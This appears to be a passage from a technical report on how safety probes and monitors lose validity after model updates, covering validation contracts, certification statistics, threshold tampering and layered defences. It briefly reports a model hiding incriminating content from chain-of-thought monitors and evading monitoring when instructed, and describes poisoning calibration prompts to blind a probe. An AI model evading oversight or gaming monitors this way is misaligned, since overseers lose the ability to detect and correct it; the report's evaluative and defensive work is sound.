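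Repair can't help with a behaviour that the old labels never included. Suppose a developer trained a probe to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then launched an agent that sometimes deletes users' files without permission. A perfect repair would restore the probe's original performance on cyberattack requests. The probe would pass every test on the stored prompts, but those tests wouldn't show whether it detects the deletions. The developer has to define the new behaviour, collect and label examples of it, and then build and validate a new probe.

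## What does an out-of-date validation do to a safety claim?

A probe's test results can become evidence in a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also limits its definition to a particular training or deployment context. Any claim about a probe in the argument needs the same kind of limit. A complete claim might read: "On this build of the model, for English chats of up to 10,000 tokens, this probe at threshold T misses at most 5% of requests for help with cyberattacks, with 95% confidence."

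After a model update, the safety case needs a claim about the new system, and the old test supports that claim only with an additional argument that its results still apply.

### Eight parts and three levels

The table sets out the eight fields of Gao's contract for agent monitors.

| Field | What it specifies | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The property or behaviour that the monitor predicts | The company widens its definition of misuse |
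| Observability | What a monitor without access to activations could see at the same moment | The agent's logs no longer include tool results |
| Identity | Which cases count as the same, and so can't appear in both training and test data | The agent runs on a new model |
| Timing | When the monitor reads the model, relative to the action | The monitor runs after a tool call instead of before it |
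| Unit | What an alarm counts against, such as one request or a whole task | The agent starts retrying failed tasks |
| Comparator | The monitor without activations that this one has to beat | A stronger text classifier becomes available |
| Calibration | The independent cases and the rule that set the threshold | Users arrive who write in a new language |
| Cost | Delay, memory, reviewers' time and the harm of wrong interventions | A flag now blocks a request instead of sending it to a reviewer |

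Gao's contract for the AgentDojo test includes the frozen model in its identity field, so a new model counts as a change to that field. If any field changes, the developer has to argue either that the change makes no difference or that the result carries over in some known way.

Changing only the unit of evaluation can greatly change the measured detection rate. Gao regrouped the recorded AgentDojo scores, counting one attempt per case instead of ten, and recomputed the thresholds. For a monitor that combined activations with visible text, detection at the 5% false-alarm target was 14.3% with one attempt and 2.6% with ten. At the 10% target, detection with one attempt ranged from 0% to 95.7%, depending on which of the ten attempts was used. Some of that range is due to chance, because a single attempt yields few harmful cases (14 in the first), but none of these figures could be substituted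 for another.

Gao also separates three levels of claim:

- **Representation accessibility.** A probe fixed in advance ranks unseen cases well, so the activations contain the information.
- **Restricted predictive value.** The probe also improves on a capable monitor that sees only the visible information, by more than chance would explain.
- **Alarm-policy validity.** The complete tool also works as an alarm. This requires an independently set threshold, a measured false-alarm rate within its limit, enough harmful test cases, a check that the calibration cases resemble the deployment, and a statement of costs.

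A claim that a probe misses at most 5% of attacks belongs at Gao's highest level, which none of the four case studies reached. The monitors for high-stakes inputs and upcoming refusals reached the middle level, with AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935, respectively. At thresholds meant to give 5% false alarms, they detected 64% and 72% of positive cases, below the 80% minimum Gao had set. The AgentDojo and web-agent monitors reached only the lowest level. Gao adds that even a fully satisfied contract is not a safety case or permission to deploy.

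### Arguments that an old result carries over

One way to defend an old result is to show that the new system is equivalent to the old one in the relevant respect. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) calculates how many test items this takes when a developer compresses a model. An ordinary test looks for a fall in performance, and a small sample may miss a real one. A certification test puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must declare a margin in advance, such as two percentage points, and show that the change lies within it.

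The number of items depends mainly on how often the two models' results differ, not on how hard the items are. The same reasoning applies to a probe. Let d be the share of harmful prompts on which its verdict changes, and m the margin. If changes in the two directions balance, the developer needs about

n ≈ 8.6 d/m²

prompts for an 80% chance of certification, with a 5% risk of certifying a probe whose detection has in fact changed by the full margin. If 5% of verdicts change and the margin is two points, n is about 1,070. If 1% change, it is about 215. The certificate covers only the kinds of attack among the stored prompts.

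The scoring also has to stay the same. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* reports that a different rule for extracting answers raised one model's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark from 23.2% to 56.6% on identical outputs. A revised labelling policy could similarly change a probe's measured accuracy.

Arguing by analogy with earlier updates is riskier. The probe that Shire and Kim fitted to version 0.1 of Mistral's 7B base model had almost the same false-positive rate on version 0.2 (1.01 times the old one). Version 0.2 of the chat model made the same two configuration changes, but detection fell by half after that update. The tests used different prompts and averaged over different tokens, so they don't isolate the cause. Still, a developer who had used the base model's result to predict the chat model's would have been badly wrong.

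### When some of the traffic is new

If only part of the traffic has changed, the old result still limits the damage. Let m be the validated limit on the miss rate, and ν the share of harmful requests that are of a new kind. At worst, the probe misses every new one, so the overall miss rate is at most

(1 − ν)m + ν

With m at 5% and ν at 10%, this is 0.9 × 5% + 10% = 14.5%.

The assumption that the probe misses everything new is close to what happened with the averaging probe on Gemini, which missed 99.13% of long-context attacks. It is less certain that the other 90% of harmful requests still resemble the old test cases.

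The developer also has to estimate ν, which is a share of harmful requests, not all requests. Suppose a new language makes up 2% of traffic, and its users are ten times as likely as others to ask for something harmful. That language then accounts for 17% of harmful requests, and the limit rises to about 21%.

The bound is uninformative after a model update because every request produces new activations. That makes ν equal to 1, so in the worst case the probe misses everything. The developer needs test results on the new model, or an argument for equivalence, to make a stronger claim.

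Even where the bound applies, 14.5% is an average over all harmful requests, and people can choose what form their requests take. Someone who writes only in the new form may face a miss rate of 100%. If others learn that the new form works, the probe's weakness itself causes ν to grow, and if half of all harmful requests come to use that form, the worst-case average rises to 52.5%. The average therefore describes careless or uninformed misuse much better than determined misuse.

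### What silence is worth

Safety cases may also rely on a probe's silence, for example by treating unflagged requests as probably harmless. How much that silence is worth depends on the detection rate. Let h be the harmful share of all requests, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. Among requests that the probe doesn't flag, the harmful share is

h(1 − d) / [h(1 − d) + (1 − h)(1 − f)]

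The table applies this to the update of Mistral's chat model, in which detection fell from 0.738 to 0.365. The figures are for a hypothetical 100,000 requests, 1% of them harmful.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests flagged | 738 | 365 |
| Harmful requests missed | 262 | 635 |
| Benign requests flagged | about 990 | about 54 |
| Harmful share of unflagged requests | 0.27% | 0.64% |
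| Share of flags that are correct | 43% | 87% |

Before the update, the absence of a flag reduced the probability that a request was harmful from 1% to 0.27%, but afterwards it reduced it only to 0.64%. If the detection rate fell to the false-positive rate, the absence of a flag would give no information about whether a request was harmful.

The number of flags would fall by three-quarters and the share that were correct would double, which would look reassuring to the operator.

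A developer may want to use a month without alarms as evidence that some rare behaviour isn't happening. If the behaviour happened k times, and the probe detects each instance independently with probability d, the probability of no alarm is (1 − d)ᵏ. At a detection rate of 0.738, a month without alarms is evidence against three or more instances, with 95% confidence. At 0.365, it is evidence only against seven or more, and at 0.1, only against 29 or more. Instances of one behaviour are likely to resemble each other, so a probe that misses the first may miss the rest, in which case a month without alarms is much weaker evidence.

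Some probes raise no alarms because they can't. The infinite threshold in Gao's web-agent test made alarms impossible, and so would the invalid numbers that Khatri found in Gemma's 16-bit activations. A developer who wants to count a lack of alarms as evidence should therefore run known harmful prompts through the deployed system during the same period and record how many the probe flags.

### Void, discounted or one layer among several

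People could treat an out-of-date result in a safety case in at least three ways. They could consider it void until someone repeats the test, give it less weight, or accept it because the probe is only one of several safeguards. The choice depends partly on the standard of evidence. A worst-case standard requires the claim to hold for the most damaging update or attacker that the developer can't rule out, while a typical-case standard requires it to describe how much harm the probe prevents on average.

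#### Void until renewed

When a result is called void, the safety case has to succeed even if the probe catches no attacks, though the probe can stay on because it may still catch some. This requirement suits a worst-case standard, because before a retest nobody can rule out a loss like the one in Mistral's chat model. Gao's software follows a similar rule, which Gao calls "fail-closed". If required evidence is missing, it lowers the level of the claim instead of assuming that the evidence would have been favourable.

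The main objection to voiding a validation result whenever something changes is that almost anything counts as a change. If a harmless move to another graphics processor voided the result, developers would throw away good evidence and might postpone useful updates. They can avoid this by listing in advance which changes void a result, with test data to justify each exemption. After a model update, rerunning stored prompts is quick, so the result needn't stay void for long.

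A renewed result meets a worst-case standard only if nobody has tampered with the stored prompts. Shire and Kim replaced ten of the 1,000 benign prompts used to reset a probe's threshold with the harmful prompts that scored highest on the updated model. The reset rule lets ten prompts reach the threshold, so those ten pushed it above the score of every benign prompt. The probe still flagged 1% of the reference set, as intended, but now caught only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts. A developer who checked only the false-alarm rate on that set would have recorded a successful renewal.

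#### A discounted weight

Discarding a stale result seems wasteful when most updates do little harm to detection. Across the nine updates in the second phase of Shire and Kim's study, the average detection rate fell from 77.9% before the update to 75.6% after it. A developer who discounted old results by the average drop would deduct about two percentage points.

The discount is reasonable on average but far too small in the case that matters most, a failure like the one on Mistral's chat model, where the right deduction was 37 points. One such failure in nine updates is too little data to estimate how often they happen. The 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from 0.3% to 48%, and even that assumes the nine updates are a random sample of those a developer might make.

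A discount for out-of-date validation works better if it treats ranking and thresholds separately, because a probe's ranking often survives changes that its threshold does not. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* advises anyone deploying such a probe to recalibrate it and measure its false-positive rate on their own data. A stale result is therefore decent evidence that a probe is worth keeping and repairing, but poor evidence for any particular miss rate, which the safety case needs.

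#### One layer among several

*AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of research papers, describes layered defences from Anthropic and Google DeepMind in which probes screen all traffic and classifiers that use more compute examine only the flagged cases. The classifiers can correct the probe's false alarms, but they never receive the attacks it misses. If the classifiers confirm 95% of the harmful requests that reach them, a drop in the probe's detection rate from 73.8% to 36.5% lowers the whole system's detection rate from 70% to 35%.

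A second detector that reads all the traffic gives more protection. If it misses 20% of attacks, independently of the probe, the share that gets past both still more than doubles, from 5.2% to 12.7%. If the probe also misses every attack that the second detector misses, the share is 20% both before and after, so the probe was adding no protection even before the change.

The model's own refusals are another layer of protection, and an improvement there can outweigh a probe that has become less accurate. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a probe missed 20% of the requests that Sol failed to refuse, about 8.2% of all the attacks would get past both layers. With Astra's refusal rate, the probe could miss 96% of the unrefused requests without raising that total.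 These miss rates are hypothetical and don't describe the detectors OpenAI uses, and the test prompts don't represent ordinary misuse.

An update can also weaken the model's refusals. *Frozen Input-Harm Probes Under Compression* (2026), the anonymous study of pruning that Shire and Kim describe, found that a frozen probe's AUROC did not indicate whether the compressed model still refused harmful requests. A model can represent a request as harmful and answer it anyway, as the models that Lee and colleagues fine-tuned did. Pruning also lowered the probe's flag rate, so compression may weaken the probe and the refusals at the same time. A developer therefore needs to retest both.

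The layered argument is sound if the other layers have passed their own tests on the new system and are sufficient without the probe. The safety case then does not rely on the stale probe at all. If the other layers are sufficient only with the probe, the argument still depends on the probe's miss rate, which nobody has measured on the new system.

For common, low-stakes misuse, a typical-case standard may be enough, and a developer might reasonably give an old result less weight but still rely on it for the few days before a retest. But an average miss rate is the wrong measure for harms that a single missed request could cause. Gao similarly notes that the guarantees of certified thresholds cover an average case from the calibration population, not an attacker who adapts.

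### Writing an expiry condition into the claim

A developer writing a safety claim can specify what would invalidate it. The claim would list the model build, numerical precision, chat template, scaffold, languages, maximum input length, labelling policy and threshold for which the test holds. Software can compare most of that list with the deployed system and suspend the claim if they differ. The safety case would then rely only on the arguments that don't use the probe. Gao recommends a similar system, a registry that attaches the eight contract fields to every monitor score and rejects scores affected by drift.

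The claim also needs an expiry date, because traffic can change in ways the software doesn't detect. Signatories of the EU code might also have to update the safety report if they suspend an important claim.

Each renewal adds another chance of error, and Gao notes that a certified threshold doesn't come with a joint guarantee over a series of redeployments. If a developer certifies a new version every month, with an independent 5% risk of error each time, the chance of at least one wrong certificate in a year is 46%. Splitting a 5% yearly risk equally across the 12 certificates solves this, but it raises the minimum number of benign cases needed to certify a 1% false-positive limit from 299 to 546.

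The effect of an expired claim depends on what else supports the safety case. In its plans for safety cases, AISI argued that models at the time lacked the capabilities needed for certain severe risks, such as irreversible loss of human control. For those risks, capability tests were sufficient, and a stale probe barely weakens such an argument. As models become more capable, the argument has to rest on safeguards instead, so a single model update can invalidate a probe's test results and make the safety case depend more heavily on them.

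### What developers have stated

Astra is an example of that change. OpenAI concluded that Astra is its first model to meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and justified the release by the strength of the safeguards. Developers' published commitments are more explicit about retesting models than about retesting the detectors used on them.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls for protocols to detect dangerous capability levels throughout a model's lifecycle. This is a commitment to recheck what the model can do, which is separate from rechecking a probe. Google DeepMind says in its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) that it may update its cards with new evaluations as it revises a model.

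Anthropic's Alignment Science blog describes training probes on the activations of the model they guard, so each probe is specific to that model. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, one set of Anthropic's probes reads the activations of every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 together, so a change at any layer could alter the score. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview also has sections on emotion probes, as part of a welfare assessment, and on suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested. Such findings describe the model assessed, and a claim about its successor would need new measurements.

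OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) illustrates why a monitor needs retesting on each new model. OpenAI monitors its models' chains of thought, the written reasoning they produce before answering, and found that Astra was better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling that reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes did. These monitors read text, not activations, but testing them only on the older model would have overstated how well they work on Astra.

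The card also shows how quickly published results can become out of date. OpenAI warns that its figures for earlier models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from those it published at launch. It also advises against directly comparing scores across cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change. Within a month of publishing the card, OpenAI added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. In this report's terms, dots were a new scaffold on an existing model.

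Less public information is available about Astra's activation probes. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI says that it added activation classifiers to detect cyberabuse in GPT-5.6. It also describes regression tests to make sure that its defences still cover every jailbreak found in earlier rounds, along with new attacks by its latest automated red-teaming models. It doesn't say there whether it retrained or retested the activation classifiers for Astra, and it refers readers to the system card for more detail on safeguard testing. The card's main jailbreak results measure the model without its production classifiers, so they can't show whether OpenAI did either. OpenAI may well have retested the classifiers without saying so in the post, but an outsider can't use their performance on GPT-5.6 to support a claim about Astra.
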